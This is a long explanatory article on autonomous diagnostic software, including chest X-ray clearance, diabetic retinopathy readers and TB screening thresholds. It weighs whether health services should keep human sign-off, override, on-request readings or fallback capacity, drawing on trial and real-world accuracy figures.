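# Should a patient always have a route to diagnosis that does not depend on an algorithm?

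## What it means for an algorithm to be a patient's only diagnostic path

Diagnostic algorithms are computer programs that take medical information, such as an X-ray, a photograph of the retina or a patient's typed account of symptoms, and return a finding. Most of them advise a clinician, who then looks at the same material. Queen Victoria Hospital (2026), part of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), introduced one in August that marks findings on chest X-rays and helps put the X-rays in order for review by a reporting clinician. A smaller number of programs issue the result without a clinician checking it. People disagree about whether health services that use such programs should have to keep a human route to diagnosis, and both sides say they are defending patients' interests.

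Suppose a general practitioner sends a man with a lingering cough for a chest X-ray. A program scores the image below its alarm level and reports it as "normal" within minutes. No radiologist, the specialist doctor who interprets medical images, looks at it. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) propose roughly this workflow for the UK in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, though the clinician could still ask for a radiologist's review. British rules currently forbid it because a human must sign the final report. Elsewhere in Europe, companies can legally sell software for this purpose. One maker, Oxipit, says in *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* that the program reports only the X-rays it rates as clearly normal and leaves anything doubtful to the hospital's radiologist.

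### Readers and thresholds

A *reader* is the person or program that interprets a test, such as a radiologist or a trained grader. The program is the *sole reader* for the man with the cough. The next patient's X-ray shows a shadow, so for that patient the program is only the *primary reader*, which reads first and determines who, if anyone, reads next. The radiologist who reads the image next is the *second reader*. Software performs *autonomous clearance* when it reports normal tests on its own and passes every other test to a human.

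*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German breast screening programme, where two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either sees something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Among the 461,818 women in the study, the clinics recalled about 42 in every thousand and found cancer in about six, so most recalls were false alarms.

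A reader's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the reader clears. Raising one usually lowers the other in a program, because the program outputs a score and somebody has to choose the *threshold* at which it flags a patient.

In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) ran one commercial program on 1,670 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals and compared its output with the judgment of three chest radiologists. The program scores ten kinds of abnormality from 0 to 100. The researchers subtracted the highest score from 100 to get a measure of normality, then set two cut-offs on it.

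| | Cautious threshold | Maker's default |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays cleared as normal, of 1,670 | 314 | 753 |
| Cleared X-rays with an urgent finding | 4 | 28 |
| Normal X-rays still left for a radiologist, of 479 | 225 | 37 |
| Sensitivity to any abnormality | 95% | 74% |
| Specificity | 53% | 92% |

Both columns describe the same program at different settings. The 74 per cent looks worse than it is, because 202 of the 311 abnormal X-rays missed at the default setting showed only clinically unimportant findings, such as an implanted device. But the cautious setting still missed four urgent findings, including a mass at the root of the lung that a CT scan confirmed. If the man with the cough had had that mass, the program would have reported his X-ray as "normal". The maker did not design the program to clear normal X-rays, so the figures illustrate the trade-off better than they predict the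 error rate of a product built for that purpose.

Published "sensitivity" figures need careful reading, because the word can refer to recognising normal X-rays or to finding disease. In the summary of their paper, Schalekamp and colleagues use it for the share of *normal* X-rays that the Dutch program recognised, which was 92 per cent at the default setting. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), a review of eleven studies, lists the program's sensitivity as 92 per cent in a table where the word refers to finding disease. The reviewers appear to have copied the wrong figure.

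A high rate of correct "normal" results can also mislead when the disease is rare. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026) cites a sample of 346 emergency X-rays in which 99.7 per cent of the patients a program cleared of a collapsed lung did not have one. Only four patients in the sample had a collapsed lung, and the program missed one of them.

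### Three senses of "only path"

Only the program analyzes the man's X-ray, but his GP also makes judgments about his care. The GP has listened to his chest and knows whether he smokes, while the program has only the image. Nash and colleagues point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even after a normal X-ray. A patient can survive a wrong "normal" result if someone who knows these things is still thinking about his case.

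An algorithm can also be the only way into care, in which case it acts before any test is done. Several British practices and the NHS itself now use software to sort patients' requests. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported in July 2026 on a tool in the NHS App that directs people to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care, though patients can still contact the practice in other ways. Building Better Healthcare's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in GP practice waiting times* describes another system that guides patients whether they ask for care online, by phone or in person. If patients cannot bypass that system, someone it wrongly sends home may never get an X-ray.

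Finally, an algorithm may be the only method the health system still has. This can happen slowly, without any rule against human reading, as departments stop hiring and readers fall out of practice. The patient notices nothing until the program breaks down. If too few people can still read the day's X-rays by then, the GP can't make up for the shortage, however willing they are to help.

### Four duties

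Calls for "a human in the loop" run together four duties that fall on different people at different moments.

A *sign-off duty* is a rule that a clinician must review and approve every result before it counts. Under this rule, a radiologist reviews the man's X-ray after the program has scored it and before the GP receives the result, so the program is no longer the only reader and the man waits in the radiologist's queue. Sectra's product listing, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, describes normal studies as "signed off automatically", which is not sign-off in this sense because a person must approve the result.

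*Override* is a clinician's decision to depart from the program's output, in either direction. The GP who orders a CT scan despite the "normal" report overrides it, and so does the radiologist who dismisses the shadow flagged on the next patient's X-ray as a harmless scar. A duty to preserve override requires the hospital to give those clinicians the authority and means to disagree, but it does not require them to look at anything, and a GP with no reason to doubt the report will file it.

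With an *on-request alternative*, a patient gets a human reading only if he asks for one; otherwise, he gets the program's. The man might ask at the X-ray department, in which case his image goes straight to a radiologist, or he might ask after the "normal" report arrives. He would know to ask only if he knew that software was involved, which is why Nash and colleagues want hospitals to label such reports as AI-generated.

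A *standing fallback* is human capacity that the service keeps ready to read everyone's images, including the man's, if the program fails, drifts or leaves the market. (A program drifts when its accuracy changes over time, for instance because the hospital has bought new X-ray machines.) It does nothing for him on an ordinary day. The Berlin company Vara, which in September 2026 announced European certification for a program that clears normal mammograms, describes a fallback in which monitoring software watches each site and returns it to full radiologist reading when cancer detection, recall or other signals leave set limits. MedTech Dive reported that at least one radiologist must always read every mammogram the program does not clear. But a site that has kept only enough radiologists to read those mammograms could have nobody to read the rest when it switches back.

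The White House's *Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback*, a non-binding text from 2022, distinguishes between opting out in favour of a person, human consideration before high-risk decisions, and a fallback that providers should staff, assess and maintain for as long as the automated system runs.

A service can meet one duty and fail another. Vara's arrangement provides a fallback but no sign-off for the mammograms it clears. According to *How AI helps your GP understand your request*, a guide for patients from the supplier Accurx, a member of staff reads every request sent through a GP practice's online form, but the form gives patients no way to opt out of having software read it too. Doctors may also have permission to override software but not feel able to use it. The White House text describes a hospital that refused a woman pain relief because its software had confused her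 medication history with her dog's. Even after she found the cause, the doctors were afraid to go against the system.

Sign-off is the hardest to judge from outside, because a signature looks the same whether or not the signer checked carefully. In the German screening study, radiologists using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those without a tag. Reading times alone can't show whether the radiologists were sensibly spending less time on easy images or beginning to show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a program's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

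A right to a human reading is worth little when nobody is free to do the reading. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate of 330,000 X-rays in the UK waiting more than 30 days for a report. If the man with the cough insists on a radiologist and joins that backlog, he will wait a month or more for a reading that a program could give him today. If his hospital employs no radiologist, he can request a human reading, but nobody there can provide it.

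### The dispute in outline

In April 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a conference that the hospitals could immediately replace many radiologists with AI if regulation allowed. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reported his belief that software is already better than people at spotting breast cancer. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that letting AI alone read scans would immediately harm and kill patients. Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* reported both views.

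For requiring a human route:

1. Every program wrongly clears some patients who are ill.
2. Nobody notices at the time, because a cleared test leaves the queue.
3. A human reader would find a worthwhile share of those patients.
4. A health service owes its patients a safeguard against serious hidden error when it can supply one.
5. Therefore the service should have to supply a human reader.

Against requiring one:

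1. Readers are scarce, so time spent on tests that a program would clear correctly comes out of other patients' care.
2. Waiting harms some of those patients.
3. Human readers find little in the tests that a good program clears, and they miss disease themselves.
4. No rule for protecting patients deserves support if it harms more of them than it saves.
5. Therefore the law should not require a human reader where a program does at least as well.

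In both arguments, the first three premises are empirical and the fourth is moral. Some of the empirical premises are hardly in doubt. Programs do miss disease, with sensitivity ranging from 67 to 99.9 per cent in the review by Vasilev and colleagues. Radiologists are scarce, at least in Britain, where Nash and colleagues put the shortfall at 30 per cent.

The main disagreement is over how much a human reader adds once the program has found nothing. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues compared a program with the reports that Danish radiologists had written in ordinary practice. The program flagged 99.1 per cent of abnormal chest X-rays, and the radiologists' reports flagged 72.3 per cent. For critical findings, the figures were 99.8 and 93.5 per cent. Some of the gap may be an artefact, since a doctor who saw an old scar and thought it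 not worth mentioning would presumably count as having missed it. The program also flagged X-rays so readily that it cleared only 7.8 per cent of them all, which would have saved the radiologists very little time.

The German study comes closer to measuring the value of a doctor's sign-off. Human readers found 20 cancers among about 155,000 mammograms that the program had tagged as normal in the AI group, or about one for every 7,700. Supporters of a mandate can cite the 20 women whose cancers were found, and opponents can cite the hours of reading it took to find them. But the figure does not isolate the value of sign-off, because in many of these cases only one of the two radiologists was using the software, so the doctor who raised the alarm may never have seen the tag.

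Neither argument, as it stands, shows which of the four duties a health service should have. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists could re-read a random sample of cleared X-rays, which would expose a failing program without the sign-off on every result that hidden error seems to call for. The argument from scarcity is strongest against sign-off, which takes a reader's time for every test. It is much weaker against an on-request alternative that few patients use, and it can even support a standing fallback, since a service already short of readers is the least able to find more on the day its program stops. Some patients would want a person to read their test even if the program were more accurate, and whether a health service owes them that cannot be decided from error rates.

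## Algorithms that diagnose diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis on their own

The argument from scarcity is strongest where nobody is free to read the test. Diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis are good test cases because health services already let software read the images for both without a human reader. Since 2018, American clinics have been able to use a program that reads eye photographs without a doctor, and since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has accepted software in place of human readers for tuberculosis X-rays.

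### An eye test in a primary-care clinic

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Early treatment often saves a patient's sight, but most patients notice nothing until the disease is severe, so they need regular examinations while they still see well. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. They tested IDx-DR (since renamed LumineticsCore), a program that gives a result during an ordinary primary-care visit.

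A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. In the trial, these operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours' training. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the pictures are in focus and properly exposed, and whether they show the right part of the retina. If the pictures fail, the operator has up to three attempts to retake them, then gives the patient drops to widen the pupils and has up to three more. Once the pictures pass, another algorithm searches them for specific signs of damage, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines these into a single result for the patient. If the program detects "more than mild" disease, the clinic refers the patient to an eye doctor. Otherwise the patient should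 repeat the test in a year. IDx-DR issues both results itself, while Scotland's retinal grader only clears normal photographs and people assess the rest.

The trial enrolled 900 adults at ten primary-care sites in 2017. IDx, the company that made the program, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and kept the company away from the results until the end. To establish who had the disease, specialist photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of retinal thickness, and three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote. Of the 819 patients with usable results from both methods, 198 had more than mild disease on the photographs, and the program flagged 173 of them. The published sensitivity is 87.2 per cent, and the specificity is 90.7 per cent after a correction for the extra high-risk patients the researchers recruited.

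Most of the 25 patients the program missed had moderate disease. It flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form, and by the photographic standard it flagged 37 of the 38 whose sight was under threat. A patient with moderate disease who returns a year later can be diagnosed then, so a miss does less harm than it would in a test that people take only once. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite older studies in which ophthalmologists using an ophthalmoscope found 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases. Those doctors examined other patients, so their results can't be compared directly with the program's, but they show that human examination can also miss the disease.

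The program never obtained pictures good enough to grade for 33 of the 852 patients who had a grading from Wisconsin, so 96.1 per cent got a result. Ten of the 33 (30 per cent) had more than mild disease, compared with 24 per cent of the patients with a result, so a clinic can't assume that "insufficient quality" means a patient is healthy. The published sensitivity leaves these ten patients out. A clinic that sent them home would catch 173 of 208 people with the disease, or 83 per cent. Referring them to an eye doctor would avoid missing these ten at this step, provided an eye doctor is available and they go.

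A program that replaces a doctor's examination can also miss other diseases, which its sensitivity for diabetic eye disease doesn't measure. Eleven patients in the trial had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma. The program cleared six of them because its designers had built it to look only for diabetic disease, but a doctor examining the same eyes might have noticed the hollow.

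The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in 2018 for people aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It was the first program in any field of medicine authorised to diagnose without a clinician's interpretation. A competitor, EyeArt, followed in 2020. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* reproduces its maker's figures of 96 per cent sensitivity and 88 per cent specificity. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a much larger test in England, covering 30,405 screening episodes, EyeArt caught 95.7 per cent of cases needing referral.

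### Does a result on the spot get more people into care?

Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, ran a randomised trial called ACCESS with 164 people aged 8 to 21 who had diabetes and had not had an eye examination in the previous six months. Half had their eyes photographed and read by software during a diabetes appointment, although the FDA had not cleared the program for people that young. The rest got a referral to an eye doctor and a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the software group had completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22 per cent) in the referral group.

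The program flagged 25 young people, and 16 of them, or 64 per cent, went on to see an eye doctor. Wolf and colleagues compared this with 22 per cent in the referral group, but that figure covers everyone in the group, who knew only that they were due a check, whereas the 64 per cent covers only people who had just learned that they might have eye disease. Counting everyone, 16 of 81 saw an eye doctor in the software group and 18 of 82 in the referral group. The software therefore changed which young people saw an eye doctor but did not increase the number who went. None of the 18 in the referral group had the disease. A retina specialist's review of the photographs put the program's specificity at 78.9 per cent, which implies that about 15 of the 25 it flagged were false alarms.

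A shortage of eye doctors doesn't explain why so few in the referral group went for an examination. Wolf and colleagues list the barriers families commonly report: transport, the time for another appointment and confusion about whether the examination is necessary. Denmark has a similar problem, even though private ophthalmologists usually do the screening. *Patient acceptance of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* reports that 36 per cent of Danes with type 2 diabetes missed their recommended screening interval in 2023.

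ACCESS removed the extra trip and the human reader at the same time, so it can't show which change produced the benefit. A trial in Rwanda called RAIDERS came closer to isolating the effect of the reader. Researchers photographed 827 patients, and *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that they randomised the 275 whom the software had flagged. Some heard the result at once, and others heard only after a human had graded the pictures, as they would under a sign-off duty. Of those who heard at once, 51.5 per cent attended their referral, against 39.6 per cent of those who waited. The gap only just reached statistical significance and was far smaller than the gap in ACCESS. The two trials measured different outcomes, but they suggest that much of the benefit comes from having a camera in the clinic. A clinic could also take the photographs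 during the diabetes appointment and send them to a human grader elsewhere.

Software that reads eye photographs on its own can also free specialists' time where they are overwhelmed. Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, studied an eye clinic in Bangladesh with three specialists and far more patients than they could see. Their trial, B-PRODUCTIVE, randomised 105 clinic days. On 51 of them, eligible patients with diabetes whom the software cleared could finish their visit without seeing a specialist, and 331 of 494 did. Patients with a positive result or ungradable photographs still saw one. Completed visits by patients with diabetes rose from 1.14 to 1.59 per specialist hour, a 40 per cent increase.

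Specialists saw about 1.12 patients with diabetes an hour on both kinds of day, so the whole gain came from the 331 patients who went home without seeing one. Judged against human graders, the program's sensitivity was 93.9 per cent, which implies that roughly five of the 331 had the disease. The participants who went on to a specialist had more complicated conditions on average than those on ordinary days. But the clinic scheduled 0.61 eye treatments a day with the software and 0.70 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial shows that a clinic can get through its queue faster, which helps the people waiting, but it doesn't show that more of them got treated.

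Results from everyday services vary widely. In a national programme in Thailand, software assessed 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites and detected 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening disease, about as well as retina specialists, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*. *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) reports that missing and poor-quality photographs are a problem in real-world screening, even for programs that did well in controlled settings.

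The most worrying recent figures come from a community health centre in Moga, in northern India. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) compared a program with human graders on 686 eyes. The program found 78.9 per cent of the eyes that needed a referral but only 26.5 per cent of the eyes with macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can destroy reading vision. The graders judged 50 eyes ungradable, many because of cataracts, and the program recognised only about four of them. It presumably issued results for the other 46 or so from photographs that trained people couldn't read. The study also gives a sensitivity of 99.6 per cent for retinopathy of any grade, but the program reported retinopathy in only 124 eyes and the graders in 189. The 99.6 per cent therefore looks like the share of *healthy* eyes recognised,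 as in the Dutch X-ray summary.

### Scoring chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis (TB) usually attacks the lungs, where it can leave marks that show on an X-ray. The software gives each X-ray a score, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 depending on the product, and the screening programme chooses a threshold. People who score above it give a sputum sample for a molecular test that detects the bacterium, while those who score below it usually get no further test for TB. The software therefore never diagnoses TB on its own, but its score alone can exclude someone from further testing.

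WHO's 2021 recommendation allows software "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 or over in populations that need screening, both to screen them and to sort patients who arrive with symptoms. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, an expert group looked at three products, each set to find 90 per cent of TB cases, and compared how many healthy people the products and human readers cleared. Both sets of results varied widely from place to place, and their ranges overlapped. The group added that in many countries general practitioners with no training in radiology read the X-rays, probably less well than the readers in the studies. Its main reservation was that the software couldn't detect any lung disease except TB.

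A WHO (2025) guideline repeats the recommendation unchanged. A draft specification for manufacturers, WHO (2024), applies only to software that replaces the human reader, not software that assists one. It leaves national programmes to determine whether patients end up better off. In June 2025 WHO announced that six products had met its performance standards, in a statement that appears in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO still excluded children under 15 and reminded services to confirm a positive screen before starting treatment.

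WHO also advises each programme to calibrate the threshold on its own population. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reasons. When researchers in South Africa set twelve commercial products to the same score of 0.5, sensitivity ranged from under 50 per cent to 89.1 per cent. A single product's results also shift when the threshold, the patients or the software version changes, as examples in the review show.

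| What changes | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.68 (Philippines) | Molecular tests saved | 24.9% | 41.9% |
| Threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.68 (Philippines) | TB cases missed | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| Patients have HIV (Zambia) | Sensitivity | 90% | 82% |
| Patients have had TB before (South Africa) | Specificity | 87.3% | 37.3% |
| New software version, old threshold | Specificity | 45.8% | 23.1% |

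Old scars can look like active disease, which is why there are so many false positives among former TB patients. At the South African setting, a programme would send more than six in ten healthy former patients for a sputum test. HIV leads to missed cases instead, because TB can leave fainter or less typical marks on the X-ray when the immune system is weak. A human reader may not solve that problem. In a community survey in rural South Africa, expert radiologists judged the X-rays of 19 of 99 people with confirmed TB to be normal.

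Chen and colleagues conclude that a low score must never delay a sputum test that a patient's condition calls for. This requires that clinicians be able to override the software, not just sign off on its results. A nurse who sees a feverish, coughing patient with HIV needs the authority to order the test whatever the software reports.

Calibration takes work, and programmes sometimes put it off. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*, a report from a Maputo clinic for people with advanced HIV, says Mozambique's national TB programme adopted a manufacturer's default threshold of 0.5 pending local calibration. Clinicians at the clinic still looked at the X-rays themselves and did not let the score decide who got tested. A programme that relies on the score has to test some of the people the software clears to find out how many cases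 the software misses. The Philippine project tested few of these people, so its figures for missed cases are estimates.

### The access argument

These cases support a narrower version of the argument against requiring a human reader, limited to places where readers are missing:

1. In some places nobody qualified can read the test soon enough to help the patient.
2. If the law requires a human reading there, patients get a late diagnosis or none.
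3. Late diagnosis costs some of them their sight or their lives.
4. A program reads the test well enough that patients do better with it than with the delay.
5. The patients whom it flags can get treatment.
6. A rule meant to protect patients should not apply where it leaves them worse off.
7. Therefore the law should not require a human reading in those places.

The harm of late diagnosis is the least controversial part of the debate. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* cites an estimate that screening and early treatment cut the risk of blindness from diabetic retinopathy by about 56 per cent. More than ten million people develop TB each year, and *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* notes that over three million of them are never reported to health authorities.

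It is harder to say whether anyone can read the test, because an image can be sent to a distant reader. Remote graders have been reading eye photographs for about two decades. Where such a service works, patients wait some days for a human reading, and the Rwandan trial suggests that this wait keeps roughly 12 in every 100 flagged patients from reaching care. A faster service might get some of those patients to care. Where there is no such service, or its backlog runs to months, requiring a human reading can leave patients without a diagnosis.

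Remote readers can also make the software more useful. Kim and colleagues describe a programme at Stanford in which specialists read the images after the software. The programme had a sensitivity of 95.5 per cent and a specificity of 98.2 per cent. High specificity matters most where there are few eye doctors, because each false alarm takes up an appointment that somebody with the disease needs. A service with few graders might do best to have them check only the photographs the software flags.

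The claim that patients do better with the program has to be established for each product and place. It seems sound for IDx-DR in the American clinics that tested it, but doubtful for macular oedema in Moga. WHO's recommendation doesn't establish it for TB either, because a product that meets the standard can still miss many cases if the threshold is badly chosen. A health service that wants to use the access argument therefore owes its patients local testing, which needs some expert readers or laboratory tests, though far fewer than a sign-off duty would.

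Like the wider argument from scarcity, this one counts mainly against requiring a human to sign off on diagnoses. It still allows for a human reading on request wherever images can be sent to a small remote service. A standing fallback is harder to provide, because a district that never had a reader has nobody to turn to when the software fails. If the district can't afford a fallback, a failure leaves its patients where they were before the software arrived.

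### Objections to the access argument

The history of eye screening doesn't fit well with some people's objection that the argument leaves poor places with a lower standard of care, where software reads the tests of the poor while doctors read those of the rich. IDx-DR went into American clinics first, and in the ACCESS trial it reached young people whom the usual referral had failed. Participants who had never had an eye examination before the trial were more often Black and on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

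But the objection does apply to careless uses of "better than nothing". A poor program can be worse than nothing if a patient skips an examination she would otherwise have sought because her result was "normal". A woman in Moga with macular oedema and a clear report might wait another year while her sight gets worse. Budgets can lower the standard too. A TB programme that raises its threshold because it can't pay for more molecular tests is choosing to miss more cases, and a radiologist's signature would not fund those tests. Chen and colleagues want affected communities to take part in such choices, which at least prevents a budget decision from being presented as a technical setting.

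Software may also delay hiring. A health ministry that can report full screening coverage has less reason to train graders and radiologists, so the shortage that justified the software could become permanent. Abramoff and colleagues present software as an alternative to expanding the workforce, since training people takes money and time. A finance minister could use the same reasoning to cut training budgets. The trial can't show whether this will happen. Its specialists stayed busy because patients were still waiting, but it covered only 105 clinic days, and a change in hiring would take years to appear. The risk is a good reason to make any exemption from human reading temporary and to review it against the number of readers in training. Leaving today's patients without a result is harder to justify, because their disease will progress during the years it takes to train a new radiologist.

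Finally, a positive result does little for a patient who isn't treated. Nearly half of the flagged patients in Rwanda who got an immediate result still didn't attend their referral, and neither did more than a third of those in ACCESS. Wolf and colleagues cite attendance of only 5 to 30 per cent after earlier remote eye screening. TB programmes also lose patients who don't give a sputum sample or never start treatment. These losses reduce the benefit behind the access argument, and eliminate it in a district with no treatment.

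However, they don't favour a human reader over a program. A radiologist's positive result is equally useless to a patient who can't reach a clinic, and it usually comes later. The objection does mean that if nobody in a district can treat diabetic eye disease, the health service should pay for treatment before it pays for either kind of reader.

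## Algorithms that clear normal chest X-rays and harmless skin lesions

Britain has radiologists and dermatologists, but too few, so the strongest form of the access argument doesn't apply there. Supporters of autonomous clearance rely instead on the wider argument from scarcity, because specialists spend much of their time confirming that people are healthy.

If a program clears an abnormal X-ray, the image leaves the queue and perhaps nobody looks at it again. Flagging a normal X-ray by mistake is less serious, because a radiologist then reads the image, as would have happened without the program. Designers therefore set the threshold so that the program clears only the X-rays it scores as least suspicious, which lowers its specificity. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which programs set up this way had a sensitivity above 99 per cent but a specificity of only 28 to 67 per cent. Out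 of 1,000 normal X-rays, such a program would clear between 280 and 670 and leave the rest for a radiologist. These false alarms can also do harm, since a flag may influence the radiologist who reads the image and lead to unnecessary tests.

### Two older programs

Autonomous clearance is older than the current generation of software. In 1998 the FDA approved AutoPap, a machine that searched cervical smears for abnormal cells, as a primary reader. It ranked the slides, and a laboratory could file up to a quarter of them, those least likely to contain disease, without anyone looking at them. MAVARIC, a large British trial published in 2011, included the machine, by then renamed FocalPoint. Staff whom a machine directed to the suspicious parts of each slide found about 8 per cent less serious disease than staff who searched the slides unaided, and the researchers advised against the change.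 This result is stronger evidence against using software as an aid than against using it to clear slides. Automated clearance of smears matters less now because English laboratories first test samples for the human papillomavirus, which causes nearly all cervical cancer, and look for abnormal cells only if they find the virus, which leaves far fewer normal slides to clear.

Scotland's retinal grader has lasted longer. In a 2007 study of 6,722 patients, Philip and colleagues found that the program flagged about 90 per cent of those with retinopathy or unusable photographs, while human graders flagged about 87 per cent. Its specificity was 67 per cent, against 95 per cent for the humans. The national screening service adopted the program, but it did much worse on English patients' photographs. In a 2016 study by Tufail and colleagues, it classified every patient as either diseased or ungradable.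 Human graders in an English service using it would still have had to read everything, so the service would have missed nobody at this step but saved no work.

### ChestLink and the Danish studies

According to Nash and colleagues, Oxipit's ChestLink was the first program to receive a class IIb CE mark for reporting chest X-rays with no abnormality. The mark lets Oxipit sell ChestLink in the European Union for that purpose, but it doesn't show that hospitals have stopped reading the X-rays ChestLink clears. Vasilev and colleagues note a lack of large studies on how a national health service would pay for such products or fit them into its routine. British hospitals can't let ChestLink report X-rays on its own while a human has to sign every report. Oxipit expects automation to extend first to a larger share of healthy patients and later to certain diseases.

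ChestLink's best-known test took place in Denmark (Morton, 2023, *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*). In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues ran the program on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients, 1,100 of whom had abnormal X-rays. It correctly cleared 120 X-rays, 28 per cent of the normal ones, and wrongly cleared ten abnormal ones. One of the ten showed a critical finding, a faint patch of pneumonia, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*.

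The program reported ten of 1,100 abnormal X-rays as normal, a sensitivity of 99.1 per cent. But a patient with a "normal" report needs to know how often such reports are wrong, and ten of the 130 that the program issued were wrong, or one in 13. The rate is so high because most of the X-rays were abnormal and the program cleared few of the normal ones.

In a second study, published in 2024, Plesner and colleagues measured how many more X-rays a program could clear if it were allowed to miss more disease. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that two chest radiologists sorted 1,961 X-rays into 1,231 "remarkable" and 730 "unremarkable" ones without seeing the program's output. Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* gives the program's specificity at three levels of sensitivity. The approximate counts below are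 based on those figures.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared, of 730 | Remarkable X-rays cleared, of 1,231 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 179 | 1 |
| 99% | 47.1% | 344 | 12 |
| 98% | 52.7% | 385 | 25 |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9 to 99 per cent clears about 165 more unremarkable X-rays and misses about 11 more remarkable ones, or 15 more cleared for each extra miss. Lowering it again to 98 per cent clears only about three more unremarkable X-rays for each extra miss. A hospital with this program would have little reason to go below 99 per cent.

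The program made fewer critical misses than the radiologists had in their original reports at every sensitivity above 95.4 per cent. But Plesner noted that the program's mistakes were, on average, more serious for the patient. Both can be true if the radiologists left out trivial findings, such as old scars, much more often than the program did.

### Half a million X-rays in Moscow

Vasilev and colleagues pooled eleven studies in a January 2026 review. The programs' average sensitivity was 97.8 per cent and their average specificity was 94.8 per cent, though the plausible range for specificity ran from 53 to 99.7 per cent. If 45 per cent of patients had something abnormal, programs this sensitive would miss an abnormality in about 99 of every 10,000 people tested. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low, partly because five of the eleven studies had a high risk of bias. They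 still concluded that the software is ready for clinical practice.

The review also reports that programs cleared 42.3 per cent of X-rays on average, which is a poor guide to what any hospital could expect. The reviewers call it a weighted average, but it is the plain mean of the twelve percentages in their table, so a sample of 810 X-rays counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Weighting by size would raise the average to about 77 per cent, which would be no more useful because two enormous studies would largely determine it. In one of them, from India, the program cleared 99.8 per cent of a million X-rays and missed a third of the abnormal ones. The table also lists 28 per cent for the first Danish study, but that is ChestLink's clearance rate for normal X-rays, and its rate for all X-rays was much lower.

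The reviewers treat a study from Moscow as the best benchmark. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* (2025) has the same lead author as the review, Yuriy Vasilev. Between May and September 2024, three programs analysed 575,549 chest X-rays from adults having routine preventive examinations. The researchers set all three for maximum sensitivity, and the programs cleared 54.8 per cent of the X-rays. The researchers report clinically important errors in 0.05 per cent of cases, but that percentage includes X-rays passed to radiologists, where the programs could not cause a miss. The 290 errors were 0.09 per cent of the 315,491 cleared X-rays, or about one in 1,090.

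Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy (2025), in *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans*, classified the errors:

| What the programs missed | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Infiltrates or consolidation (hazy or solid patches in the lung) | 188 |
| Nodular shadows | 78 |
| Widening of the central part of the chest | 9 |
| Fluid around the lung | 5 |
| Other important findings, including two cavities | 10 |
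| Unimportant findings, mostly healed fractures | 121 |

Pneumonia and tuberculosis can cause the hazy patches, and a nodular shadow can be a tumour. Most of the missed nodules were small, but twelve were more than 10 millimetres across.

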